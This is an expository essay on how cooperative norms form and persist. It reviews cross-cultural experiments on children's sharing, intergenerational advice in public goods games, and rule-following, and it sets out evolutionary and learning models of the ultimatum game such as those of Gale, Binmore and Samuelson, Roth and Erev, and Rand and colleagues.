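Among adults, 54% of the Americans shared, compared with 20% of the Shuar and 20% of the Hadza. In ordinary dictator games some years earlier, Americans gave 45% of the stake on average, the Shuar 34% and the Hadza 26%, so Americans were the most generous in both versions.

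The adults then watched two short videos. In one, a local adult said that sharing was right and keeping both tokens was wrong. In the other, the adult said the opposite. Players picked the video they thought was more correct, except for the Hadza, who skipped this step because the researchers had to shorten their session. People who preferred the generous video were much more likely to have shared. People were also more likely to share if others in their society preferred that video, even after the researchers controlled for each person's own preference. House and colleagues take this as evidence that people follow what their society considers right, and not only their private convictions.

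The evidence for this is weaker than a sample of 255 would normally provide, because it comes from comparing seven societies, and the confidence interval for the effect almost reaches zero. An either-or answer is also a crude measure of someone's own view, since a person who feels strongly that sharing is right gives the same answer as one who barely leans that way. If strong feelings are more common where most people favour sharing, the society's average answer will help to predict choices even if nobody cares what others think.

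Until children were about 8, how adults in their society played did not help predict how the children would play. After that it did, and the link became statistically reliable at around 9 or 10. The pattern was the same when the researchers used adults' opinions about the right choice instead of their behaviour, and they could not tell which of the two children were following. The two can differ. Adults in Phoenix shared only about half the time, but were much more likely to call sharing right.

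Older children in Pune and Tanna did not fit the pattern, because they shared less than the adults there. House and colleagues point out that adults in both places were divided about which choice was right, so children may have had no clear norm to learn. This explanation is reasonable, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

### Changing what children hear

Children could come to resemble local adults without learning from them if each child separately discovered which choices worked best there. To test for learning, House and colleagues showed each child in six of the societies one of three videos, chosen at random, before the child made the choice. The videos differed only in whether the adult said that sharing was right, that keeping both tokens was right, or that either was fine.

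The videos had large effects. If 30% of a group of children would share after being told that either choice is fine, an estimated 65% or so would share after the generous video and about 14% after the selfish one. Children responded reliably to the generous video from about age 6 or 7, and a little more strongly as they got older. In Berlin and Phoenix they already responded at age 4, but otherwise the response developed in much the same way everywhere.

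House and colleagues conclude that children everywhere develop a similar readiness to follow norms at a similar age, and that societies differ because their norms differ. On this view, a Shuar child and an American child learn in the same way but behave differently because they learn different norms.

A child who has just heard an adult call one tray "good to choose" may pick it to please the adult, much as a player in a dictator game may share because the experimenter seems to expect it. House and colleagues raise this possibility for Berlin and Phoenix, where young children followed the video but did not yet share like local adults when the video was neutral. *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* describes a test that is less open to this objection, in which children worked out the norms of a new setting from brief exposure and followed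 them only in that setting.

Children know about norms well before they will give something up to follow them. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* (2026) reviews experiments in which three-year-olds saw an adult use an object once and then protested when someone else used it differently. In another experiment, German children aged 6 to 9 were more likely to share when invited to share as they thought they should than when invited to share as they wished. They apparently knew the norm but did not always want to follow it.

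Whether giving leaves children with less for themselves also affects when societies diverge. In earlier research by House's group in six societies, when children lost nothing by giving, they became steadily more willing to give as they got older, and societies barely differed. When giving left them with less, children everywhere became less generous as they approached middle childhood, and then became more like the adults of their own society. House's later study did not find the early dip. Children faced their partners in the earlier games but were alone in the later one, and being alone may have made the youngest less generous.

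### Fairness, trust, forgiveness and honesty

A single choice between two trays measures only a small part of cooperation. In *The emergence of cooperative behaviors, norms, and strategies across five diverse societies*, Amir, Ahl and colleagues (2026) used four tasks to measure fairness, trustworthiness, forgiveness and honesty in 413 children aged 5 to 13 from the urban United States, Canada, Peru, rural Uganda and Shuar communities. They also asked 163 other children and 86 adults from the same five societies what the right thing to do was.

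In the fairness task, a child used a wooden apparatus to accept or reject uneven divisions of candy with another child. For example, one child might get four pieces and the other child one. As in the ultimatum game, rejecting the division left both with nothing.

The youngest children behaved similarly in all five societies and mostly acted in their own interest. Between about 8 and 13, their behaviour moved towards local norms. In some societies, older children began to turn down divisions that favoured them. Duke University's *How Cultural Norms Shape Childhood Development* reports that Shuar children concentrated on not wasting candy, and that adults in their communities thought this was right. The interviews show that Shuar children were learning a different rule, though their choices alone might have made them seem slow to learn fairness.

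The four behaviours did not all develop in the same way. Fairness and trustworthiness moved towards adult norms with age. Children often knew they should be honest before they consistently were. Forgiveness hardly differed between societies, since children and adults everywhere agreed that people should forgive accidental mistakes. Katherine McAuliffe, who led the research group, was surprised that people preferred forgiveness to punishment. She suggests in Boston College's *The emergence of cooperation* that earlier experiments may have overstated how much people want to punish by giving them no alternative to it.

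Shared attitudes to forgiveness suggest that not all cooperative behaviour needs a local explanation, and an older study of fairness supports this. Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015) tested 866 pairs of children in seven societies with a similar task. By middle childhood, children in every society objected to getting less than the other child, but children in only some societies objected to getting more. Norms seem to matter most where fairness requires people to give something up for someone else.

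The pattern for punishment is less consistent. *Across six societies children engage in costly third-party punishment* (2025) covers 535 children aged 5 to 15 who could intervene when one absent child treated another selfishly. Older children punished selfishness more often than younger ones in Canada, India, Peru and the United States, but not in Uganda or Vanuatu.

These studies compared children of different ages rather than following the same children as they grew up, so a difference between a 6-year-old and a 12-year-old might reflect schooling or some other change in the community between their births. It is also unclear whom children learn from, and McAuliffe's group is comparing the influence of adults and of other children in four of the same countries. Children's own experiences matter too. House and colleagues cite research in which children who lived through civil war between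 the ages of 7 and 12 became markedly more egalitarian, while those who lived through it between 3 and 6 did not. People may be unusually open to all kinds of influence in middle childhood, not only to instruction.

### Advice from earlier players

Experimenters can imitate how norms pass between generations by having one group of adults instruct the next. Andrew Schotter and Barry Sopher used this method in 2003 to study how conventions arise. One group played a game and wrote advice, which the next group read before playing.

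Chaudhuri, Graziano and Maitra (2006), in *Social Learning and Norms in a Public Goods Experiment with Inter-Generational Advice*, applied the method to the public goods game. They passed on the advice in three ways: each player saw only their own predecessor's message, every player saw all the messages, or every player saw all the messages and the experimenter also read them aloud.

When the experimenter read the advice aloud, players contributed a lot and fewer free-rode. The advice mostly urged people to give generously. Chaudhuri and colleagues think it worked by making players optimistic about what others would give, and suggest that close-knit communities may be able to sustain contributions without punishment.

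Reading a message aloud tells each player, besides its content, that everyone else has heard it and knows that everyone has. A conditional cooperator who privately reads "give all 20" learns what one former player recommends. If the whole room hears it, the cooperator has some reason to expect others to give 20, and therefore to give a lot as well. This fits the definition of a norm as something people expect of one another, and it might explain why communities repeat their rules in public.

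Another possible explanation is that some players of this game mistakenly think giving will make them money, and a message telling them to give strengthens that mistake. Testing this would require knowing whether players who followed the advice understood that giving cost them money.

*Breeding Cooperation* (2015) describes an experiment in which players received advice from an earlier generation and talked during the game. Cooperative advice led them to give more and to talk more cooperatively. In a 2010 version of the paper, advice from the earlier generation was at least as powerful as talk within the game.

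However, the experimenters chose which messages to pass on. The experiment shows that cooperative advice works when it reaches people, but not whether people left to themselves would pass it on more often than cynical advice.

Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, ran series of groups of ten undergraduates without relying on that kind of selection. Each group played a public goods game for ten rounds. Players could write to one another and punish people who did not contribute, and the punishment worked better when more players joined in. In one experiment, each new group heard the previous group's written advice. In another, some members of the old group stayed on. Over the generations, groups got better at coordinating their punishment.

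Coordinated punishment may be easier to pass on than unconditional giving. A player who learns that punishment works only if many people take part has learned something useful about the game, whereas a player advised to give when nobody punishes free-riders must act against their own interests every time they follow the advice.

### Habits that outlast the rules

People might also acquire generous habits without anyone telling them to be generous. In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand argue that people who live under rules that make cooperation profitable get used to cooperating, and keep cooperating where it isn't profitable.

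They tested this with students at Harvard. Players first played a series of prisoner's dilemmas, each with a new partner. After every round, the computer decided at random whether the same pair would continue. In one version, pairs continued with probability 7/8, so a game lasted 8 rounds on average. Mutual cooperation paid each player 4 units a round, mutual defection paid 1, and defecting against a cooperator paid 5. Two players who always cooperated could expect 4 × 8 = 32 units each. A player who always defected, against a partner who cooperated only in the first round, could expect 5 + 7 × 1 = 12.

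In the other version, each pair had only a 1/8 chance of continuing after each round, and defecting against a cooperator earned 6 units. Steady cooperation had an expected payoff of about 4.6 units and immediate defection about 6.1, so the prospect of future rounds never made cooperation worthwhile.

After about 50 rounds, everyone played one-shot anonymous games, including the public goods, dictator and ultimatum games. Players from the cooperative environment were substantially more generous. Higher earnings don't explain this, because the researchers had given them less money at the start to compensate. The difference in dictator giving also remained in an online version where the recipients were strangers who had taken no part in the earlier rounds, so players weren't simply repaying kind partners.

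The effect was much smaller among players who did well on a test of reflective thinking. Peysakhovich and Rand infer that the first stage changes people's automatic responses, which reflective people are better at overriding. In a second experiment with 122 students, players from the cooperative environment were also more willing to punish selfishness towards others. Across the experiments, they were more likely to say that most people can be trusted.

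These results are striking because random assignment produced differences within a single group of students like those researchers usually find between countries. But the main experiment had only 96 players in six sessions and compared two artificial environments with each other, so the cooperative one may have made students more generous, or the uncooperative one may have made them less so. It's also unclear how long the effect lasts. If 50 rounds can change what people give, another 50 can presumably change it back, so a single dictator game may reflect someone's recent week as much as their upbringing.

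*From good institutions to good norms* adds a control group that faced no punishment. Players who first took part in a repeated public goods game with punishment by a central authority later gave more in a dictator game than the control group did. The experience had no significant direct effect on their willingness to punish others, only an indirect effect through their generosity. This does not quite match the earlier result, so there is better evidence that habits of giving spread from one setting to another than that habits of punishing do.

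Habit spillover supports one part of the cultural explanation, which is that people internalise conduct and carry it into games where it costs them money. It is weaker evidence that they learn this conduct from others, because players in the first stage could have learned what paid from their own earnings. In the same way, people in a country with reliable courts and long business relationships might become generous to strangers even if nobody taught them to share as children. This explanation is close to the ecological account, but it adds habit to explain why people's behaviour in a one-shot game lags behind the incentives.

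### Whom do players copy?

Most theories of cultural evolution depend more specifically on people copying what is common or what succeeds. Three research groups have looked for this kind of copying in cooperation games, and none found the pattern that would best protect a costly norm.

Shakti Lamba returned to the Pahari Korwa for a study published in 2014 and ran public goods games in 14 villages. She found little sign that people copied either the majority or the highest earners. If neighbours do not copy one another's contributions, copying can't explain why contributions continue to differ between villages.

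In *Social learning and the demise of costly cooperation in humans* (2017), Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West varied what players of a public goods game could see of other people's decisions. Seeing others never increased cooperation and usually reduced it. Cooperation was lowest when players could see how successful people behaved, because players preferred copying them to copying common behavior, and the successful people were those who gave less. By the last round, median contributions had dropped below 3 units out of 20 in all the versions where players received information. They were zero in five of the eight versions designed to test social learning, though each of those had only 24 players.

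Lamba's finding suggests that people may not learn how much to cooperate by copying at all, while Burton-Chellew's suggests that they do copy and that copying gradually reduces cooperation. A defender of the theory therefore has to show that people do copy, and that some of this copying favours behaviour that lowers their own payoff.

In *Social Learning Strategies and Cooperative Behaviour*, Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2021) let players choose which information to use. Groups of four played online for six rounds. Each player could put up to 10 units a round into a fund, which the experimenters doubled and shared out. Some players could see the group's average contribution, what the highest earner had done, and what the player with the best score in an earlier quiz had done. The researchers then compared statistical models with different combinations of copying rules.

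The two best models both included copying high earners, and together received 61% of the statistical support. The four models that included conformity received 10% in total. But a model with no copying received 14%, and it predicted almost as well as the best model. Contributions stayed at about 6 out of 10 units throughout. In simulations, the general willingness to cooperate that players brought to the game explained the results much better than anything they copied while playing.

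Evidence from daily life is more favourable to social learning. *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment* describes a study of Hadza foragers, which found that some camps remained more cooperative than others even though people moved between them. How much a person put into a public goods game depended on how much their current campmates put in. People may adapt to the camp they join, but they may also choose camps where people are like them, so this evidence is not conclusive.

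### How defenders of the theory answer

One reply is that the experiments leave out punishment, which can make free-riders earn less than givers. In the earlier example, three givers each spent 2 dollars on punishment and still ended up behind the free-rider. If each spends s dollars instead, a giver ends with 30 − s dollars and the free-rider with 50 − 9s, so the givers are ahead once s is above 2.50. At 3 dollars, each giver has 27 dollars and the free-rider has 23, so someone who copies high earners will copy a giver.

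In the model from *Migration, acculturation, and the maintenance of between-group cultural variation*, payoff-biased copying therefore works much like conformity. It keeps cooperation common where it is already common enough, and harsher penalties for defectors make that point easier to reach. This is a good reason to reject the claim that copying successful people always destroys cooperation. It doesn't explain why anyone would spend the 3 dollars to punish, since a giver who leaves the punishing to the other two ends up better off than they do.

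Another reply is that people don't judge success by money alone. *Evolution of conditional cooperation in public good games* assumes that people also care whether a role model earned their money in ways that others approve of. This is plausible, since many people would hesitate to imitate a rich swindler. Watson's experiment found little sign that players copied prestigious people, but it defined prestige as scoring well in a quiz among anonymous strangers, which is a weak substitute for the standing of a village elder.

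The most important reply, in my judgement-free reading of the evidence, is about timing.

The children's studies suggest that people learn how to treat strangers mostly between about 8 and 13. Adults who play with strangers for an hour may be learning the game's payoffs, and may have learned their norms long before. Watson found that players brought their willingness to cooperate to the game, as this view predicts.

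Other views predict this too. A general willingness to cooperate could come from genes, or from a mistaken idea of how the game works. Placing the important learning in childhood protects the theory from experiments on adults, but makes it depend heavily on evidence about children. That evidence shows that children come to resemble local adults and follow norms they have just heard, but it does not yet show whether they copy majorities, successful people, or simply whoever is in charge.

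The confusion hypothesis complicates the argument for both sides. Players who already understood the game would learn nothing from seeing a rich free-rider or from the earnings display that Burton-Chellew and Guérin tested. People who copy a free-rider might therefore be correcting a mistake rather than giving up a norm.

People copy majorities in some laboratory tasks, especially when they have many options to choose from and can copy accurately. In those tasks some answers are better than others, and the majority's choice is a clue to which. But when a majority contributes to a common fund, that is no evidence that contributing pays. *Societal background influences social learning in cooperative decision making* reports that people in China and the United Kingdom differ systematically in how they learn from others, so results from European students may not apply elsewhere.

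### Following a rule that costs money

People might follow a norm against their own interest because it is a rule, and not only because they copy others. To test this, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, ran online experiments with 14,034 people and removed almost every ordinary reason to obey.

In the basic task, a player moves a circle across a screen, past a red traffic light, to a finish line. The player starts with 20 units of money and loses one every second. The instructions state that the rule is to wait at the light until it turns green, and also that players earn the most by moving as fast as possible. Nobody watches the players or punishes them for going through the red light, and nobody else gains or loses. Players who waited gave up about half of what they could have earned.

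Even so, 70% waited. Some of them may not have been paying attention, because only 58% waited when players had to answer questions beforehand about how to earn the most. About 60% waited in a version with no traffic light, where the rule was to wait in a grey area until a cross disappeared, and the rate was similar among students in a laboratory in Nottingham. Other researchers have found similar rates in a task where people sorted balls into buckets, including in a comparison of five countries.

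The researchers then asked new participants what they would do if various proportions of other people followed the rule. About 20% would follow it however few others did, and 34% would break it however many others followed it. Another 31% would follow it only if enough others did, and the rest gave answers with no steady pattern. Of all the people in these experiments, those who would always follow the rule probably come closest to having internalised it, because neither money nor other people's behaviour affects their decision.

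Compliance was about 55% even when going through the red light harmed no one and carried no risk of punishment. In another version, going through the light cancelled a 1-dollar donation to the Red Cross, which raised compliance by only 7 percentage points. Adding a 90% chance that violators would lose all their money raised it to 78%.

This supports the cultural explanation, since a person who will lose money to obey a pointless rule will probably do so for a rule their community cares about. But the experimenters explicitly stated the rule just before the choice, and no one tells players in the dictator game to split the money evenly. For rule-following to explain generosity in that game, players must already have a rule about sharing and recognise that it applies.

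In one experiment, players saw the recorded movements of up to six earlier participants on their screens. When everyone they saw waited, compliance was not significantly higher than the 77% recorded when players saw nobody, but a single rule-breaker in a group of two or more reduced it by about 8 percentage points. When all six broke the rule, 55% of players still waited. People who had seen others break the rule were also more likely to break it later, when they were alone again. Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues (2025), in *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule‐Following*, likewise found that seeing violations leads to more violations.

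These responses are much weaker than conformist transmission requires. A conformist who believes that nine in ten people follow a rule should follow it more than nine times in ten. Yet when participants imagined that 81 to 100% of others waited, only 56% said they would wait. When they imagined that no more than 20% of others waited, 28.5% said they would.

A rough calculation shows where such people would end up. Take 90% and 10% as the midpoints of those two ranges and draw a straight line between the answers. If p is the percentage who waited last time, the percentage who wait next time is

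28.5 + 0.34 × (p − 10).

If compliance starts at 90%, it falls to 56%, then 44%, then 40%, and settles at about 38%. If it starts at 10%, it rises to 28.5% and eventually reaches the same 38%. When the calculation uses the behaviour of players who saw others on the screen instead of these imagined scenarios, compliance settles near 75%, again regardless of where it starts.

With conformist transmission, a population can settle at either a high or a low level of compliance depending on where it starts, but these players would settle at the same level from any starting point. Two societies of such people would end up with very different levels only if they also differed in something else, such as how they punish rule-breakers or how many of their members obey regardless of what others do.

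## Models in which learning leads to fair offers

Learning from earnings reduces contributions in public goods games, but in the ultimatum game it can lead people to make fair offers and keep making them, even if they all care only about money. The most profitable offer depends on which offers responders will refuse, and responders who never receive a low offer don't learn that refusing one loses them money.

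### A smaller ultimatum game

Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, reduced the game to two offers so they could solve it by hand. Two players have 4 units to divide. A high offer gives them 2 each, and the responder always accepts it. A low offer gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1 if the responder accepts, and both get nothing if the responder rejects it. The self-interest prediction is that the proposer makes the low offer and the responder accepts it.

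Now suppose many proposers and responders meet at random. Let x be the share of proposers who offer high, and y the share of responders who would accept a low offer. A high offer earns the proposer 2. A low offer earns 3 with probability y, or 3y on average. High offers therefore earn more on average when y is below 2/3.

A responder who accepts low offers earns 2 from high proposers and 1 from the rest, for an average of 2x + (1 − x), where x is the share of high proposers. One who refuses low offers averages 2x. The difference is 1 − x, the chance of meeting a low offer.

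To turn these earnings into a process, Gale and colleagues use the replicator equations, in which the share of people using a strategy grows at a rate equal to its earnings minus the average. The equations come from biology, but they also describe people who occasionally compare their earnings with a varying aspiration and, when disappointed, copy someone at random. Proposers earn 2x + 3y(1 − x) on average, so

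rate of change of x = x × [2 − 2x − 3y(1 − x)] = x(1 − x)(2 − 3y).

The same steps for responders give

rate of change of y = y(1 − y)(1 − x).

Acceptance of low offers always rises, but more slowly as high offers spread. Once every proposer offers half (x = 1), neither x nor y changes, whatever the value of y. If y is below 2/3, no proposer can gain by offering less. The game therefore has a line of equilibria in which everyone offers half and between zero and two thirds of responders would accept less.

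Whether a population ends up making only high offers depends on where it starts. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that y²(1 − y)/x stays constant. Suppose half the proposers start by offering high and 30% of responders would accept a low offer. High offers then take over, and change stops when about half the responders would accept a low offer. If 50% of responders would accept a low offer at the start, high offers rise to 59% and then die out, because the share of responders who would accept a low offer passes two thirds while some proposers are still offering low.

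In the first case, responders who refuse low offers survive without any sense of fairness, because low offers are so rare that refusing them costs almost nothing.

### What noise adds

Nothing returns a population to an equilibrium on this line once it has moved away. If a few proposers keep trying low offers, responders gradually accept them more often, and once the acceptance rate passes two thirds, fair offers collapse.

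Gale and colleagues therefore assume that a small share of people learn the wrong behaviour, as if they had mistaken the game for another. In the small game, these people choose each option half the time. This adds a term to each equation that pulls the share choosing each option towards one half, with strength δP for proposers and δR for responders. Low offers made by mistake push acceptance up, while responders' mistakes pull it back towards one half, which is below two thirds.

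When the noise is small and nearly everyone offers high, the two forces balance where

δR / δP = y(1 − y) / [(2 − 3y)(2y − 1)].

This equation has a solution between one half and two thirds only if responders are at least 3 + 2√2, or about 5.8, times as noisy as proposers. If they are ten times as noisy, nearly all proposers end up making the high offer and 53% of responders are willing to accept less, provided the population starts close enough to that state. The result depends only on the ratio of the two noise levels, so it holds however rare mistakes become.

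Responders could plausibly be that much noisier than proposers. When low offers are rare, how responders treat them hardly affects their income, so they have little reason to work out the best response. Proposers' choices, by contrast, affect their income every time.

In a fuller version with 40 units and 40 possible offers, Gale and colleagues made the noise depend on how much each side had at stake. Starting from an even spread of strategies, proposers ended up offering 9 units, or 22.5%, in all 16 settings tested. Gale and colleagues ask readers not to remember this number, because it depends on what people do when they make mistakes. The small game is just as sensitive to its assumptions. If a successful low offer earned 5 instead of 3, proposers would do better with low offers even when half the responders refused them, and fair offers would disappear at any noise ratio. The calculations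 are much stronger evidence against a confident prediction of tiny offers than for any particular fair share.

### Learning from one's own earnings

Players in an experiment see their own earnings but not how the whole population is doing. *Learning in Extensive-Form Games* (Roth and Erev, 1995) presents a learning rule that uses only those earnings. Each possible choice has a number called a propensity, and a player picks a choice with a probability equal to its share of the total propensity. The player then adds whatever the choice earned to its propensity.

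Suppose a proposer has 10 units to divide and propensities that sum to 10, with 5 of them on an even split. The chance of proposing an even split is 50%. If the responder accepts, the proposer adds 5 to that propensity, and the chance rises to 10/15, or 67%. If the propensities had summed to 100, the same success would have raised the chance from 50% to only 52%. Because the sum grows as players earn more, they learn quickly at first and slowly later, as psychologists have found in many other tasks.

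Proposers learn faster than responders under this rule. A proposer who demands 9 units and is rejected gets no reinforcement for that demand, while one who asks for 6 and gets it adds 6 to the tendency to ask for 6 again. A responder who accepts 1 unit adds only 1 to the tendency to accept such offers. Proposers usually give up greedy demands before responders have learned to accept them, and responders then see few low offers to learn from.

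Roth and Erev checked the rule against the ultimatum games that Roth's team had run with students in four countries, where each student played ten rounds with changing partners. They started each country's simulations from its students' first two rounds. In the Israeli simulations, the most common demand typically rose from 50% to 60% of the stake by about the fourth round, and the Israeli students made the same move by the tenth. In the Slovenian simulations, the most common demand was typically still 50% after 1,000 rounds, and the Slovenian students also stayed at 50%. Results of the simulations for Japan and the United States fell between these two and depended more on chance.

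This is good evidence about how play changes with experience, but much weaker evidence about where fair offers come from, because the most common first-round demand was half in all four countries and the simulations started from that pattern. When Roth and Erev instead started 100 simulations from random propensities, the most common demand after 100,000 rounds ranged from 2 to 9 units out of 10 and was most often 6.

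Fair offers may not last. In a version of the model where players kept trying similar choices and gradually forgot old results, all five of the longest simulations had, within a million rounds, reached the outcome predicted for self-interested players. For the first 10,000 rounds, this version was hard to tell from the others, and no laboratory experiment could run long enough to show the difference.

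The same rule also fits games that end in very unequal shares. When nine buyers bid for one object, both simulated and real buyers quickly bid away nearly all the profit. In the "best shot" game, two players take turns contributing to something that benefits both, and only the larger contribution counts. If both players are self-interested, the first should contribute nothing and earn 3.70 dollars, while the second pays for everything and earns 0.42. By the tenth round, this was the most common result.

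Gale and colleagues explain the contrast with a small version of the best shot game. A first player who contributes is sure to earn 0.40, while a first player who doesn't contribute earns 3.70 if the second player steps in and nothing otherwise. Contributing pays only if fewer than 0.40/3.70, or 11%, of second players would step in. In the ultimatum game, a high offer pays if fewer than 67% of second players would accept a low one, so a population can end up at fair offers much more easily.

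The best shot result is also hard to explain by a fixed dislike of inequality. A second player for whom each dollar of disadvantage is as bad as losing 50 cents would value the predicted outcome at 0.42 − 0.5 × 3.28, or −1.22 dollars, and would rather leave both players with nothing. Most second players did not do this. Norms could explain the result if people have different rules for sharing a gift and for contributing to a project, but this explanation would need evidence of those rules from outside the game.

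### Reputation and random variation

In these models, refusing a low offer never helps the person who refuses. *Fairness versus reason in the ultimatum game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000) adds a benefit to refusing, and shows that fairness evolves if proposers can learn something about which deals a responder has accepted before.

Suppose the small game is changed so that proposers who normally offer high learn, with probability r, that a responder accepts low offers, and then make that responder a low offer. Responders who accept low offers now earn x(2 − r) + (1 − x), while those who refuse still earn 2x. The gain from accepting falls from 1 − x to 1 − x(1 + r), which is negative once x, the share of proposers who normally offer high, is above 1/(1 + r). If r is 1/4, refusing earns more once over 80% of proposers normally offer high. Without this learning, the gain from accepting shrinks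 to zero as x rises but never becomes negative.

This explains fairness between people who hear about one another, but not in one-shot anonymous games, unless players carry over a habit of refusing low offers.

Rand, Tarnita and colleagues (2013), in *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game*, produced fair offers without reputation. They simulated 100 players, each with an offer p and a smallest acceptable offer q. Every player played every other in both roles. One player at a time then copied another or, with a set probability, switched to a random new strategy. Higher earners were more likely to be copied, by an amount that varied between simulations. If one player averaged 1 unit and another 0.5, the first might be copied 5% more often in one simulation and 150 times as often in another.

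When earnings strongly influence whom people copy, offers fall to the minimum. When that influence is weak, the most common strategy is to make generous offers and refuse low ones.

Part of the reason is that refusing an offer can hurt the proposer more than the person who refuses. Say two players take turns proposing how to split 10 dollars. One offers 3 and demands at least 3, while the other offers 2 and demands at least 2. The stingier player accepts the fairer player's offer, but the fairer player refuses the stingier player's offer, which leaves both with nothing in that game. Over the two games, the fairer player earns 7 dollars and the stingier one earns 3.

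If new strategies are rare, a population rarely contains more than two at once, so a strategy does well if it beats a random opponent by a wide margin. For a player who offers and demands the same share s, the expected lead is

s(1 − 2s) + s(1 − s) = 2s − 3s².

The first term comes from the player's own offers, which a random opponent accepts with probability s. The second comes from the opponent's offers that are at least s. The lead is largest when s is 1/3.

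If new strategies arrive all the time, each player faces a mixture of everything. Offering half then earns the most, and refusing anything only loses money. Between these extremes, when copying barely depends on earnings, Rand and colleagues find that the most common strategy is

p = (1 + m) / (4 + 2m) and q = 1 / (2 + m),

where m, which must be above 1, is the population size times the rate of random switching. If m is 2, people offer 37.5% and demand at least 25%.

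### How the predictions compare with real play

The table sets the models beside the pooled experiments.

| | Average or typical offer | Smallest acceptable offer | What the modellers had to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled experiments | 41.5% | 27.1% | |
| Gale and colleagues, 40-unit game | 22.5% | Anything up to 22.5% | What people do by mistake |
| Roth and Erev, after ten rounds | 45% to 50% | Estimated from the data | The first two rounds of real play |
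| Rand and colleagues, range of settings | 30% to 50% | 25% to 40% | How loosely copying follows earnings, and how often people switch at random |

Rand and colleagues come closest to real play without using it as an input. Their formulas also allow a stricter test than checking whether results fall within a range, because they imply that the offer is always half of what remains after subtracting the smallest acceptable offer from the whole. If the smallest acceptable offer is 27.1%, the formulas imply an offer of about 36%, while the actual figure is 41.5%. That is a respectable result for such a simple model, though the formulas describe the most common strategy in a limit where all strategies are almost equally common.

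They also tested their account on 140 people recruited online, who played for 40 cents. Those who said it was less clear who around them was successful offered more and demanded more. Those who thought first impressions were less accurate offered more but did not demand more. Both patterns fit the model if the first answer measures how loosely copying follows earnings and the second measures how often people change their behavior at random. That is a lot to infer from two survey questions, and people who gave different answers may have differed in many other ways.

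Akdeniz and van Veelen (2022), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game: Why do people reject unfair offers?*, re-ran the 1995 and 2013 models and argue that neither explains the data. They mainly object to how the models generate new strategies. Strategies drawn at random from the whole range average 50%, so they keep pulling offers upwards, and a modeller can get any average between zero and 50% by making earnings matter less. When new strategies differ only slightly from old ones, offers and demands fall, and earnings have to matter even less to raise them again. Rand and colleagues had also tried small changes and described the results as qualitatively similar.

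The averages can also hide a poor fit. When earnings matter little and new strategies are rare, nearly everyone in the simulated population plays alike at any moment, but their shared behavior varies widely over time. Real populations, by contrast, vary a lot internally and differ less from one another. In the simulations, offers and demands also move almost independently, so the average offer is below the average demand nearly as often as above it.

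Akdeniz and van Veelen's most general objection applies to every model in which refusals persist only as mistakes that learning has not yet removed. In such models, the most common smallest acceptable offer should be close to zero and higher demands should be steadily rarer, but laboratory players do not show this pattern. Rand and colleagues found few published distributions, some with one peak and others with peaks at both zero and half. Neither shape is a steady decline, so the objection looks sound. It favours models like Nowak's, in which refusing sometimes brings a benefit.

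*A theoretical framework to explain non-Nash equilibrium strategic behavior in experimental games* (Madadi Asl and Sadeghi, 2025) also treats generosity as error, and has the same problem. It gives each player a "temperature", where cold players maximise their payoffs and hot ones choose at random. Madadi Asl and Sadeghi estimated temperatures from the dictator games in an experiment with 240 Dutch students and used them to predict offers in the ultimatum games, and vice versa. The predicted distributions of offers agreed well with the real ones.

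That shows some consistency between the two games. But temperature measures only how far people are from maximising money, so it can't distinguish someone who deliberately gives away half from someone who is badly confused. Only 80 pairs played these games, for one euro each.

### Why different groups might learn different offers

If learning can stop at many different offers, groups with the same psychology could settle on different ones, as the small-scale societies did. One possible reason is that groups differ in who deals with whom. In *Fair Topologies*, Mosleh and Heydari (2017) simulated players who copied successful neighbours on 26 kinds of network. Offers were lowest where everyone dealt with everyone. They were higher where players formed tight communities, since fair players then mostly met one another, and where a few well-connected players dealt with many others who had few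 contacts.

Mosleh and Heydari suggest that this could account for some of the variation between societies. Their simulations support this possibility, but they did not measure any real society's network. The effect of well-connected people disappeared when no player started with an offer or demand above half, which is a more realistic starting point.

Repeated dealings give people another reason to refuse low offers. Suppose two neighbours divide 20 dollars every week, and next week's money is worth β times as much as this week's. A responder who accepts 4 dollars gets 4 every week. If refusing once would secure 8 dollars a week from then on, the responder does better by refusing when β is above one half. At a β of 0.9, the discounted total is 40 dollars for accepting and 72 for refusing. Many different divisions can be stable in such a relationship, because a credible threat to refuse anything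 less can sustain each one.

The economist Ken Binmore, who developed the 1995 model with two others, thinks the purpose of norms is to select one equilibrium from the many that the repeated games of daily life allow, so that people needn't fight over every division. On this view, norms coordinate selfish people without requiring anyone to be unselfish.

### Imported habits or changed wants

In line with Binmore's position, Gale and colleagues suggest that the way an experimenter presents the game triggers a rule that players learned in everyday bargaining, where refusing an offer can protect a reputation or keep other options open. Players follow this rule at first, start to unlearn it as they gain experience, and may eventually settle into an equilibrium of the game they are actually playing. On this account, players experience the learned habit as anger when they receive a low offer.

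This differs from the mismatch hypothesis, because people learn the habits, which can vary between societies. It also differs from the view that norms change what people want. On that view, a person who has internalised a norm of fair division would refuse 4 dollars out of 20 even after understanding that refusing will bring no later benefit.

Ordinary experiments cannot easily show whether players are selfish learners or care about fairness, because both kinds of player would make fair offers and refuse low ones at the start. Ten rounds of steady play do not settle the question either, since Roth and Erev's selfish learners can also keep playing the same way for thousands of rounds. Gale and colleagues concede that neither their theory nor fairness theories are easy to refute.

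The equations suggest a better test. Responders unlearn refusal at a rate proportional to 1 − x, which is tiny when most offers are fair. An experimenter could raise this rate by giving responders repeated low offers, each from a new stranger. Refusals should then fade within a reasonable number of rounds if they are a habit brought from outside the experiment, but continue if people want to punish unfairness and the cost stays modest.

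The dictator game offers an even cleaner test, because recipients cannot refuse and a selfish learner can only learn to stop giving. In the small game, this fixes y at 1, so the rate of change of x is −x(1 − x). If giving is only a habit, gifts from experienced, well-paid dictators who keep meeting new recipients should fall towards zero. If those gifts instead level off well above zero, that would be strong evidence that people want to give.

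Some existing evidence favours Binmore. In a bargaining experiment published in 1992, he and his co-workers steered randomly chosen players towards different equilibria at the start. Afterwards, each group described as "fair" something close to what its members had ended up claiming. People seem to adjust their ideas of fairness to what they have become used to, at least within a session. The increase in students' generosity after 50 rounds of profitable cooperation also supports this view.

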